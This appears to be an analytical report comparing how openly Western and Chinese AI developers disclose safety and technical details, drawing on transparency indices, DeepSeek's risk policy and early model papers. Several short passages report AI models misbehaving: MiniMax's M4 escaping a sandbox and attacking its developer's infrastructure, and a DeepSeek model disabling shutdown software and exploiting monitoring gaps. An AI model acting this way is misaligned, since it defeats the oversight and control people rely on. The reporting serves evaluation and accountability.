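| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | B- | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | D | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | D | C- |
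| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- | F |

The table leaves out two of the six areas, governance and existential safety, where the Chinese companies also scored badly. In existential safety, which covers human extinction and permanent loss of control, no company scored above D+.

The six Western companies average 1.54 points for what they publish about safety, and the three Chinese companies average 0.74. The Western lead comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The other three Western companies, Meta, xAI and Mistral, average 0.77, almost the same as the Chinese companies. Meta scores well above all three Chinese companies, but Z.ai and Alibaba score higher than xAI, and all three score higher than Mistral.

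The ranking varies by area. Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta and much better than xAI on current harms, which includes performance on safety benchmarks, watermarks, privacy and military use. On risk assessment, the area closest to the contents of a system card, all three Chinese companies received an F, below xAI's D-. The reviewers found "gaping holes" even in xAI's tests, including a lack of data on whether its models could do AI research.

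The reviewers described Z.ai as more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited Alibaba with disclosing more about its models' tendencies to misbehave. They listed recommendations for DeepSeek but no progress. They thought all three ratings owed more to Chinese regulation than to the companies' own initiatives.

These grades are an imperfect measure of disclosure because they also reward conduct. Half of the ten indicators for information sharing concern voluntary commitments, such as reporting under a G7 process, signing the European Union's code of practice and answering the institute's own questionnaire. Chinese companies probably have less reason to join some of these schemes. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the questionnaire, which also let them supply evidence for other indicators. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not. A company that tests thoroughly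 but publishes nothing and ignores the questionnaire is hard to distinguish from one that doesn't test, which is a flaw in a safety ranking but largely appropriate in a measure of disclosure.

Unlike the SemiAnalysis count, the Index also measures both groups in roughly the same way at several dates. The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave failing grades to both Chinese companies it assessed, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai). In the winter edition (2025), no Chinese company made the top three, although reviewers commended several practices that Chinese rules require. The July 2026 edition kept 35 indicators from the winter edition and added two. Of the eight companies in both editions, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek received lower grades, and only Meta received a higher one. The Western leaders stayed ahead throughout, and the grades show no sign that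 Chinese companies were catching up by June 2026.

That period is short and begins only in 2025. It can't show whether Western developers led on safety disclosure in 2022, but it is enough to reject a claim that the gap on this measure inverted between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

### Safety frameworks

When the institute graded the nine companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published safety frameworks, and Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral had not. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published one, a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, which is the most important change on the Chinese side since the July grades.

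DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, DeepSeek assesses in turn what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers for each area of risk.

The tiers depend on a comparison with other developers' models. Write x for the new model's level in one area, o for the level of the strongest open-weight model, and f for the level of the leading models that people can use only through a controlled service. The tiers are then

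L1 if x < o, L2 if o ≤ x < f, and L3 if x ≥ f.

DeepSeek may release the weights of an L1 model once the model passes the applicable safety evaluation. For an L2 model, DeepSeek must also compare the risk with a set of red lines, apply its safeguards strictly, consider a staged release and get approval from an internal ethics committee. The red lines draw on a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek may release the weights of an L3 model only if its analysis finds a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line.

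DeepSeek also decides separately whether to offer a model online and whether to release its weights. This addresses the weakness that Concordia AI found a week earlier, since DeepSeek's filters protect only the online service. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that every model DeepSeek intends to open must be tested in all four areas without the filters.

The tiers are based on the idea that a new model adds little danger if people can already download a more dangerous one. This is sensible for a single release, but the threshold rises as stronger open models come out. Suppose the strongest open model scores 60 on a test of hacking ability and the strongest closed model scores 80. A new model that scores 70 falls into L2 and needs the extra analysis. Once DeepSeek or a competitor has released a model that scores 70, the next one at 69 falls into L1, even though it is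 nine points above the old threshold. A series of such releases could greatly increase the hacking ability of open models without any single increase looking large. DeepSeek requires its assessors to record a model's cumulative as well as its marginal contribution to risk, which could reveal the problem if they give the cumulative contribution enough weight.

Whether a model falls into L1 also depends on what DeepSeek compares, which 刘 describes as capability and 程 as assessed risk. By capability, V4 Pro 0813 would fall into L1 in every area the policy covers, because Concordia AI found that its dangerous capabilities were lower than those of the best open models. But Concordia AI warned that lower dangerous capabilities do not always mean lower risk in use, and the model's weak resistance to jailbreaks illustrates why.

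Anthropic sets at least some thresholds in absolute terms, such as its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, which does not change when a competitor releases a model. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers also found faults in the American frameworks. They criticised Anthropic for using qualitative rather than numerical thresholds. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety advisory group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the agreement of senior executives. xAI does not tie release decisions to crossed thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if they approached a red line. In some cases a pause now depends on what competitors do, so the American frameworks have standards that can shift too.

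Since then the American companies have given some evidence that safety concerns affect their plans, which makes their frameworks more credible. OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that it had paused internal training of models to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, as 刘 reports.

DeepSeek has no such record under its policy yet. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, who come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. People responsible for launching models therefore help decide whether to launch them. Outside experts attend when the committee sees a need. 刘 doubts whether any AI company will keep voluntary promises that conflict with its commercial interests, and that doubt applies equally to the American frameworks.

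The most useful part of the policy for disclosure is DeepSeek's promise to publish a model card with every general-purpose model. According to 程, each card or accompanying technical report will give the model's architecture, parameter count and a description of its training data. It will also name the risks that DeepSeek assessed, summarise the results, including those of outside testers, and explain why the company decided to release the model. Every DeepSeek release would then probably qualify for the small group in the SemiAnalysis count with results at launch. The cards would also include the parameter count, which Anthropic's cards omit. For a model at L3, the top of the scale, DeepSeek records the safety margin internally, so the public might learn that the margin was sufficient but not how large it was.

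Other Chinese companies are moving in the same direction. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that MiniMax left some abilities of its new M4 model out of the public version and will offer them only to selected Chinese research institutions. MiniMax disclosed that M4 had broken modern cryptographic schemes with no publicly known break, escaped from a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and attacked the company's own infrastructure. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reportedly announced new restrictions as well. The Global Times has an interest in presenting this as proof of Chinese responsibility, but the M4 results are specific and reflect poorly on MiniMax's own security.

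All of this came after SemiAnalysis stopped counting in September, and long after the institute stopped collecting evidence in June. The two best measures of the Western lead therefore miss the period when Chinese safety disclosure seems to have improved most. A few documents from one autumn don't close the gap, particularly as DeepSeek's policy is still mostly a promise, but using the 3.6% figure to describe December 2026 overstates the Western lead.

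### Private tests, Western lapses and outside testers

A common reply is that Chinese developers may test their models without publishing the results, and there is some evidence for this. DeepSeek had evaluated frontier risks, the most serious kind, before it gave details of its testing in Nature, according to tech360.tv. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes Chinese developers taking part in safety tests by CAICT, a state-linked research institute. The 813 releases with no safety disclosure were therefore not necessarily untested. But unpublished tests don't narrow the gap in disclosure. They can make a model safer, but a hospital considering the model can't check the results, and neither can a foreign government.

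Another reply is that Western developers have had lapses of their own. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 in July without a system card and published a model card about six weeks later. Critics fault Chinese developers for the same practice of launching frontier models before explaining their risks. Mistral had no safety framework in the institute's latest assessment and came last, behind every Chinese company.

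These lapses refute the claim that Western developers in general are careful about safety disclosure, but they matter less to a comparison of the best developers on each side. The delays of three and six weeks were shorter than the eight months between R1 and its safety evaluation, or the more than three months before Concordia AI's report on V4 Pro. Google DeepMind still scored more than twice as high as Z.ai in 2026. The reply does hold for xAI, which scored lower than Z.ai.

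One reply is that open weights make safety disclosure less necessary, because outsiders can test the model themselves, as the US government does. CAISI, an AI testing centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluated DeepSeek V4 on benchmarks it had chosen in advance, so that it could not pick the ones that suited its conclusions. DeepSeek's technical report had presented V4 as competitive with leading American models. CAISI found it weaker on several tests that DeepSeek had not included, among them a reasoning test, a software engineering test with unpublished tasks, and a test of hacking skill. In this case outsiders corrected an incomplete picture, and the weaker hacking result was reassuring for safety.

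Chinese groups also test models for safety. In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported on tests of DeepSeek's latest model by a safety group in China. The group found that the model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring.

But outsiders can run some kinds of tests without open weights. Concordia AI tested DeepSeek's model through an online interface and included the closed GPT 5.6 Sol in the same comparison. Open weights let anyone with suitable hardware remove the filters, retrain the model to see how easily its refusals disappear, and repeat a test years later on exactly the same version, all without asking permission. The developer of a closed model can prevent each of these or allow them only for testers it has chosen.

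People who want to misuse the model have the same freedom, and they can begin on the day of release, while a careful evaluation takes weeks or months. Outside testing also requires someone with the money and interest to do it. DeepSeek's flagship attracts government laboratories and journalists, but most of the 857 models in the SemiAnalysis count probably never will. If an open model is well known, outsiders can eventually work out much of what its developer leaves unpublished about its abilities, but they can't find out what the developer knew about the risks when it decided to release the weights.

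## The case that there is no single gap: scores by kind of information

People who hold the third view accept most of the evidence for the other two. They agree that Chinese developers publish more about how they build models, and that the leading American developers publish more about risks. They conclude that the side that discloses more depends on the kind of information. Testing this view requires a single measure that covers both kinds of disclosure and both groups of companies. The Future of Life Institute's grades are too focused on safety for this purpose. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index covers everything from training data to bug reports, and it was the first edition to include Chinese companies.

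The December 2025 edition seems to be the latest. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), still showed that edition's results in July 2026. The scores therefore describe models from the first half of 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 4.

### How the Index works

The Index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, such as data, computing power and money. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its architecture, abilities, risks and release. The remaining 36 concern its use, such as who uses it, what the rules are and how outsiders can report a flaw.

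Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies in spring 2025 and scored 13. Seven companies, including Google and OpenAI, wrote their own reports on the 100 indicators. For the other six, including Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, the team compiled reports from public documents. An AI agent searched the same sources separately. On average, it found relevant information the team had missed for 13 indicators per company, and missed information the team had found for 8. It was better at finding policies spread across many web pages than at reading long technical reports.

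Two team members then scored each company on each indicator independently. They agreed in 89.4% of the 1,300 cases and settled the other 138 by discussion. The average score at this stage was about 31 out of 100, and two people who each gave credit at random in 31% of cases would agree about 57% of the time by chance. The actual agreement rate was roughly three quarters of the way from 57% to 100%, so the scoring was fairly consistent, though it still depended partly on judgment.

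Finally, the team sent each company its scores and invited corrections. Companies clarified or updated 19 indicators on average and gained almost 10 points. Anthropic and DeepSeek took part in this round although they hadn't written reports of their own.

### Scores by topic

The overall scores suggest a small Western lead. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and xAI 14, for an average of 34. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, for an average of 29. This five-point difference is half of what a typical company gained by replying to the scorers.

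The results by topic are much further apart. Wan and colleagues published each company's score on 15 of the larger topics, but not averages for the American and Chinese groups. The averages below are original calculations from those scores and weight each company equally. The gap is the American average minus the Chinese average, in percentage points.

| Topic | Indicators | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | Alibaba, DeepSeek | Gap |
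|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | 12 | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| Data properties | 5 | 0% | 20% | −20 |
| Compute | 9 | 6% | 28% | −22 |
| Model information | 4 | 6% | 75% | −69 |
| Model access | 4 | 25% | 50% | −25 |
| Capabilities | 4 | 25% | 50% | −25 |
| Risks | 5 | 35% | 10% | +25 |
| Model mitigations | 5 | 50% | 10% | +40 |
| Release | 8 | 69% | 63% | +6 |
| Usage data | 5 | 20% | 0% | +20 |
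| Impact | 7 | 18% | 0% | +18 |
| Post-deployment monitoring | 7 | 43% | 0% | +43 |
| Model behaviour policy | 4 | 81% | 63% | +19 |
| Acceptable use policy | 5 | 75% | 60% | +15 |
| Downstream mitigations | 5 | 85% | 20% | +65 |

The topics are in the Index's order, which runs from what goes into a model to how it is used. The gap is zero or negative for the first six topics, which end with what a model can do, and positive for the other nine, which begin with what harm it might cause.

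The Chinese lead is widest for model information, which has four indicators: basic properties such as size and architecture, a detailed description of the architecture, the models it derives from, and the time and computing power needed to run it. DeepSeek and Alibaba each earned the first three points. Google, OpenAI and xAI earned none. Anthropic earned one, and the totals for each indicator imply that it was for explaining what Claude derives from. An incomplete search by the Stanford team can't explain the zeros for Google and OpenAI, because both companies wrote their own reports and could have added the missing facts.

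On risks and mitigations, the American lead comes mostly from two companies. Of the six in the table, only Anthropic and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release, and only they published tests of how well their safeguards worked. Google scored 20% on risks, the same as DeepSeek, and xAI scored zero, the same as Alibaba.

Some of these percentages are based on very few points. The two Chinese companies together earned one of ten possible points for risks, so one more point would have doubled their average. The result for model information is more robust, since they earned six of eight possible points and the four American companies earned one of sixteen. Adding Meta and Mistral changes the Western averages but doesn't reverse any of the five results most relevant to this debate. The Western average is then 17% for model information, 7% for compute, 27% for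 risks, 37% for model mitigations and 40% for monitoring.

### Adding the topics up

The Index also gives real numbers for the hypothetical sum in the opening section, in which the overall winner depended on how much weight each kind of disclosure receives. Take model information and compute as technical disclosure. The American companies earned 3 of 52 possible points, or 5.8%, and the Chinese companies 11 of 26, or 42.3%. Take risks, model mitigations and monitoring as safety disclosure. Here the American companies earned 29 of 68 points, or 42.6%, and the Chinese companies 2 of 34, or 5.9%. With a weight of w on the technical side, the overall gap is

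−36.5w + 36.8(1 − w) = 36.8 − 73.3w,

which is zero when w is almost exactly one half. Anyone who cares slightly more about technical disclosure would put the Chinese companies ahead, and anyone who cares slightly more about safety would put the American ones ahead.

The near-perfect symmetry is partly luck. If technical disclosure also includes the two data topics, on which neither group does well, the Chinese lead shrinks from 37 points to 19. The Chinese companies would then come out ahead only if technical disclosure had more than about two thirds of the weight. The people who design an index set such weights when they decide how many indicators each topic gets. In this index, model information has four of the 100 points and post-deployment monitoring has seven, which is reasonable but not the only possible split.

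Wan and colleagues write that US companies do better on average than non-US companies "on every underlying subdomain", but this doesn't match their own scores. The nine US companies average about 31% on model information, against 75% for the two Chinese companies and 56% for all four non-US companies. The non-US companies also lead on capabilities, by 50% to 36%. Wan and colleagues may have meant the three broad domains, for which the statement could well be true. But a reader who took the sentence literally would conclude that US companies disclose more of every kind of information, and would miss the largest Chinese lead in the data.

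The national averages for compute raise a fair objection. The nine US companies average 28%, level with the Chinese companies, because IBM and the business software company Writer both earned full marks. Neither makes frontier models, so they belong in a comparison of countries but not in one of frontier developers.

### Openness explains part of the pattern

Some of the technical gap comes from openness, because all four American companies in the table were scored on closed models and both Chinese companies on open ones. Stanford CRFM gave DeepSeek the point for a detailed architecture because DeepSeek had posted a configuration file, which lists a model's layers and dimensions so that other people's software can run it. Of the thirteen companies scored, only the five with open weights earned this point. Releasing the weights earns another point under model access.

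Meta is a useful check because it is American and its scored model, Llama 4, was open. It scored 75% on model information, the same as the Chinese companies, but 22% on compute, 20% on risks and zero on model mitigations. Meta's results matched Alibaba's on 75 of the 100 indicators and Anthropic's on 65.

But openness doesn't explain every score. DeepSeek also earned points for disclosing its token count and training duration, which can't be learned from the weights. Openness explains even less of the safety scores. IBM's open Granite model earned every point on risks, and the open model from the Israeli company AI21 Labs earned 60%, level with Anthropic and OpenAI. A company that releases weights can also publish risk tests, so the low Chinese scores on risks reflect a choice or a difference in habits.

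### How the scorers judged DeepSeek

DeepSeek scored 32 points by meeting 11 of the 34 indicators on resources, 14 of the 30 on the model and 7 of the 36 on its use. The judgments on individual indicators show how strict the scorers were and where another team might have decided differently.

Training compute is the most debatable case. DeepSeek had published its GPU hours, parameter counts and token counts, but it got no point for the compute used in the final training run. The indicator requires an amount of computation, normally in operations, to one significant figure, with a description of how the developer measured it. The scorers acknowledged that an outsider could estimate the figure from the GPU hours, but they wanted DeepSeek to state it. This rule is reasonable because converting GPU hours into operations requires a guess about how efficiently the chips ran, and outsiders could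 guess differently.

The scorers were more generous on neighbouring indicators. They divided V3's pre-training GPU hours by the hours per trillion tokens and multiplied by 3.7 days to get 55 days, added 12 days for R1, and awarded the point for training time. They also awarded the point for training data size after combining figures from two papers. By the same standard, they could have estimated V3's compute precisely enough for the indicator from its parameter and token counts, then added a little for R1. That would have raised DeepSeek's compute score from 44% to 56%, and the Chinese average from 28% to 33%.

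DeepSeek's famous cost figure received no point either, because the indicator requires the full cost of building the model, not just the price of chip time. IBM received the point for estimating that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, including $4 million for data processing and $2 million for the final pre-training run. IBM's estimate is less precise than DeepSeek's figure but closer to what a competitor would have to spend.

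DeepSeek earned only one point in the Index's risks category, for listing the risks it had considered. Its public documents named hallucination, privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination, but not biological weapons or cyberattacks. A list that covered catastrophic risks would have earned the same point. To earn the next point, a developer has to publish measured results for most of its listed risks when it releases the model. DeepSeek published its safety evaluation in Nature eight months after releasing R1, too late to count.

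DeepSeek's zero for post-deployment monitoring looks worse than it is. DeepSeek had a button for reporting vulnerabilities by email to its security team, and users could like or dislike answers. The scorers gave no points for these because DeepSeek did not say how quickly it would respond to reports and did not summarise the feedback it received. Another indicator covers whether a company promises not to take legal action against outsiders who test its model in good faith. DeepSeek got no point for this either. Its terms of use prohibit people from probing its systems for weaknesses without permission, and one could argue that this ban makes the lack of protection clear enough to earn the point.

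A company can earn four of the seven monitoring points by stating that it has no bug bounty (a reward for people who find flaws), no policy on how outsiders should disclose flaws, no legal protection for researchers and no joint testing with governments. Those four statements would have given DeepSeek 57% on this topic, the same as Anthropic. This makes the Index a purer measure of disclosure than the Future of Life Institute's grades, which reward good conduct. The gap of 43 points therefore shows how much less the Chinese companies say about monitoring, and doesn't measure how much of it they do.

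### What neither side publishes

On data acquisition, the gap is near zero because both groups disclose very little. Both average 17%, though they earned their points in different ways. Anthropic got credit for naming the kinds of data it uses. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes a list that includes public web pages, private data from other companies, work by paid contractors and conversations from users who agreed to share them. Alibaba instead disclosed quantities, describing 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, but according to Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, it did not earn the point for explaining how it acquired them. Neither account would tell a novelist whether her books are in the training data. Of all thirteen companies, only IBM named the sources from which it licenses data.

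No Western or Chinese company published the overlap between its training data and the benchmarks it uses to test its models. This omission from their technical disclosure matters because a model may remember the answers to questions it saw during training. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and 20 of the 100 were in its training data. If it remembered those 20 answers, it solved 40 of the 80 new questions, so its score on new questions is 50%. Twelve of the thirteen companies published benchmark results, but readers can't make this correction without knowing the overlap, and they can't easily measure it themselves because they don't have the training data.

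None of the six companies in the table disclosed the energy use, water use or carbon emissions of training. Meta did slightly better, reporting emissions of 1,999 tonnes for Llama 4, before accounting for its renewable energy purchases. Stanford HAI similarly found in *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* that all thirteen companies share little or nothing about the environmental or social effects of their models.

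DeepSeek did not disclose its energy use, but its technical disclosure lets outsiders make a rough estimate. Meta gives a peak power of 700 watts for each of the H100 chips that trained Llama 4. If DeepSeek's H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, drew the same amount, its 2.8 million GPU hours would have used up to about 2 gigawatt-hours, not counting cooling and other equipment. Nobody can make the same estimate for Claude 4 or o3 from what Anthropic and OpenAI published. Two companies can therefore both score zero on energy disclosure even though outsiders can estimate energy use for only one of them.

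None of the thirteen companies published detailed figures on how much people use their models. Anthropic came closest to describing its users' behaviour, with an analysis of a million conversations and another of the work tasks people give Claude. No company released the code and prompts that would let outsiders repeat its tests of safeguards, so readers mostly have to take the results on trust, even where the American companies lead on safety.

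### The scores since 2025

All six companies have released newer models since the scoring, and the technical gap has probably narrowed. Stanford CRFM (2025) scored Alibaba on Qwen 3, an open model. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* notes that Alibaba has kept the weights of its best models closed since late 2025. Alibaba also did not disclose the parameter count, architecture, training data or methods of Qwen3.7-Max. If Qwen3.7-Max scored zero on model information and DeepSeek kept its 75%, the Chinese average would fall to 38%. That would still be far above the American average of 6%, but only because of DeepSeek's score.

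The Chinese lead on compute could almost disappear if DeepSeek were scored on its V4 report. DeepSeek earned four compute points in 2025, for disclosing the duration of training, the chips, their owner and the division of chip time between stages. The V4 report gives no chip count or GPU hours, so DeepSeek would probably keep only the point for ownership. If Alibaba's score stayed the same, the Chinese average would be about 11%, only five percentage points above the American average.

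Recent safety changes would also raise the Chinese companies' scores. DeepSeek's contract with Concordia AI could earn it the point for disclosing who evaluates its risks, which would raise the Chinese average on that topic from 10% to 20%. Its December policy might earn it two more points, one for risk thresholds and one for a body that reviews models before release. To earn the point for risk testing, DeepSeek would have to publish results on the day it releases a model, which it promises to do in the new policy but did not do for past releases.

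## Whether Western developers once disclosed more

The evidence for a Chinese lead in technical disclosure starts with DeepSeek-V3, at the end of 2024. The gap has inverted only if Western developers disclosed more at some point before then. People who say it has inverted usually assume they did, because OpenAI and Google wrote the best-known early papers on large language models. Those papers and the ones Chinese developers published in the same years are easy to check, but the Chinese papers rarely come up in the debate.

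The papers can be compared by whether the developers disclosed each model's number of parameters, architecture, number of training tokens, data sources, training compute and training method.

### Western papers before GPT-4

For OpenAI's GPT-3, the answer is yes on all six. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reported that the model had 175 billion parameters in 96 layers and that they trained it on 300 billion tokens. They listed five sources of text and how much of the training drew on each: 60% filtered web pages, 22% pages gathered by scraping links, 8% from each of two sets of books, and 3% Wikipedia. An appendix covers compute, and the rule of thumb gives about the same answer as later tables:

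6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations,

compared with 3.14 × 10²³ in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

Brown and colleagues also disclosed that a bug had kept them from removing all the benchmark questions from the training data. Retraining would have cost too much, but they estimated the bug's effect and marked the scores it might have inflated. No company in the 2025 Transparency Index published the overlap between its training data and benchmarks, so OpenAI disclosed more on this item in 2020 than any of them did five years later.

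The paper had gaps too. OpenAI identified the two sets of books only as "Books1" and "Books2", and it kept the weights to itself.

Google disclosed a similar amount about PaLM in 2022. The model had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens. *Universal Self-Adaptive Prompting* (2023) quotes Google's description of the data, which mentions filtered web pages, books, Wikipedia, news, code and social media conversations, and adds that PaLM was trained on two large clusters of Google's TPU v4 chips. *Emergent Abilities* puts the compute at 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, about eight times GPT-3's, and lists sizes and token counts for three other models of the period, LaMDA, Gopher and Chinchilla. So in 2022 an outsider could look up the size and token count of most leading Western models.

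Meta went furthest, in February 2023. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, named seven groups of sources and gave the size of each, its share of the training and the number of times the model went through it. An outsider can check the figures against each other. Each of 2,048 chips processed about 380 tokens per second, so 1.4 trillion tokens would take

(1.4 × 10¹²) / (380 × 2,048) ≈ 1.8 million seconds,

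or 21 days, as the paper states. Meta also estimated the electricity it used to develop the models over about five months, at 2,638 megawatt-hours. The four final training runs add up to 777 megawatt-hours, or roughly 30% of the total, so most of the energy went into other work. Meta thus disclosed the scale of its experimental work in 2023, which DeepSeek left out of its cost figure for V3 in 2024.

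But LLaMA was unusual even in the West. Touvron and colleagues complained that most models relied on data that was private or badly documented, giving "Books – 2TB" as an example of poor documentation. They named four exceptions (OPT, GPT-NeoX, BLOOM and the Chinese model GLM) but said none could compete with Google's better models.

### GPT-4 and after

OpenAI published its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) a month after LLaMA. The report describes GPT-4 as a Transformer (the standard design for language models) that learned to predict the next token from public and licensed data and was then adjusted using human feedback. It contains "no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute", the construction of the dataset or the training method. OpenAI cited the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models, and said it planned to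 share more with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

The most technical section of the report is about predicting a model's performance before training it. OpenAI fitted a curve of the form

L(C) = aCᵇ + c,

where L is the model's prediction error and C is the training compute, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve predicted GPT-4's final error accurately. This is a useful result, but on the chart OpenAI set GPT-4's own compute to 1, so readers can see that the method worked without learning how much compute it took.

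Google seems to have become more secretive at about the same time. *Universal Self-Adaptive Prompting* gives PaLM's size, token count and hardware, but only the general architecture and type of training objective for its successor, PaLM 2. In the first Transparency Index, from October 2023, Stanford CRFM scored GPT-4 and PaLM 2 equally low, at 20% on data and 14% (one point out of seven) on compute. Anthropic's Claude 2 scored zero on both, but this was less of a retreat because Anthropic had disclosed little technical detail on these topics before.

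Meta changed more slowly. The model card in *Llama 2* (2023), published that July, still gives the number of training tokens (2 trillion) and GPU hours (3.3 million), but it says only that the training text came from "publicly available sources". Meta had named its sources five months earlier. When it released Llama 4 in 2025, Meta published no technical report. The model card still covered the basics, including the 7.38 million GPU hours used for training, but Wan and colleagues found that Meta no longer disclosed the stages and objectives of its training or the instructions it gave to people who wrote training examples. Meta also left out the number of chips, which it had given as 16,000 for Llama 2.

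### Chinese papers of the same years

If Chinese developers had been secretive in this period, the case for an inversion would be easy. The main papers point the other way.

*PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes a model with 207 billion parameters, trained on 2,048 Huawei Ascend chips. The paper gives the number of layers and the learning rate, and explains in detail how the team divided the work among the chips. It also gives the size of each data source, such as 299 gigabytes of e-books and 715 gigabytes of web pages, and explains how the team filtered 80 terabytes of raw text down to 1.1 terabytes. One filter removed any web page with more than three words from a hand-made list of 724 "sensitive" ones.

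The amount of training is harder to work out. Multiplying the number of steps by the batch sizes and the text length gives about 409 billion tokens, while the paper's table of how often each source repeats in training implies about 318 billion. The team had not yet decided whether to release the model.

Researchers at Tsinghua University and Zhipu, now Z.ai, went further the next year. In *GLM-130B*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) published the weights, code and training logs of a model with 130 billion parameters. They trained it on 400 billion tokens, half Chinese and half English, and named the two collections that supplied most of the text. They reported more than 30 failed trial runs and explained how they dealt with sudden spikes in the training error. They traced the spikes to one layer and reduced them by shrinking that layer's updates to a tenth of their normal size.

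Their figures are reasonably consistent with one another. The rule of thumb gives 3.1 × 10²³ operations. Spread over 768 chips and the 58 days between the stated dates, that is about 81 trillion operations per second for each chip, or 26% of the chip's maximum. The paper reports 32.5%. The team admitted that hardware failures interrupted the run many times, which would explain a difference of about this size.

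In 2022, before GPT-4, Zeng, Liu and colleagues saw their paper partly as a response to American secrecy. They wrote that both GPT-3 and how it was trained had been "intransparent to the public", and several entries for GPT-3 and PaLM in their comparison table read "undisclosed".

Developers of the other large Chinese models of the period promoted them mainly on size. Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan had 260 billion parameters, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced WuDao 2.0 in June 2021 with a figure of 1.75 trillion. Parameter count is only one of the six items, and it was the one developers everywhere liked to advertise. Alibaba's first Qwen report, in September 2023, covered models of up to 14 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's first paper on a language model, in January 2024, gave 67 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens. Alibaba and DeepSeek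 had both disclosed parameter counts and training tokens, which OpenAI withheld for GPT-4.

### The checklist by year

In the table, "yes" for data means the developer named most of its sources and gave amounts, and "partly" means it described them only in general terms. Compute counts as disclosed if the developer gave the number of operations or the chip time, or enough information to calculate either.

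| Year | Model | Parameters | Architecture | Tokens | Data sources | Compute | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2021 | PanGu-α (Huawei) | yes | yes | partly | yes | partly | yes |
| 2022 | PaLM (Google) | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes |
| 2022 | GLM-130B (Tsinghua, Zhipu) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2023 | LLaMA (Meta) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
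| 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | no | partly | no | partly | no | partly |
| 2023 | Llama 2 (Meta) | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes |
| 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes |
| 2025 | Llama 4 (Meta) | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes | partly |

GPT-3 has six clear answers to PanGu-α's four, and GLM-130B has six to PaLM's five. Differences this small depend on how one marks the doubtful cells. GPT-4 has no clear answers, and its difference from the other four models would show under any marking scheme.

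The table probably overstates disclosure on both sides, because it leaves out developers that published nothing about their models. This omission matters when the gap is defined as a share of developers. If most Western developers published papers like these in 2021 and most Chinese ones only issued announcements, the West could have had a large lead that a comparison of the best papers misses. Testing this would require a list of every flagship model from those years, including the undocumented ones.

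There is also some evidence that the Western papers were more influential. The PanGu-α team copied its method for filtering low-quality text from GPT-3's appendix. The GLM-130B team took the width of its model's layers from GPT-3 and its method of measuring chip efficiency from PaLM. One would expect Chinese developers to borrow from American papers when the Americans had the better models, but this could easily give people the impression that the Americans also disclosed more about each model.

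### The Transparency Index from 2023 to 2025

The Index has scored developers three times, with an average score of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. The scores of the Western frontier developers in the Index before 2025 are below. The 2023 figures and some of the 2024 figures are calculated from the changes that Wan and colleagues reported.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
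| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
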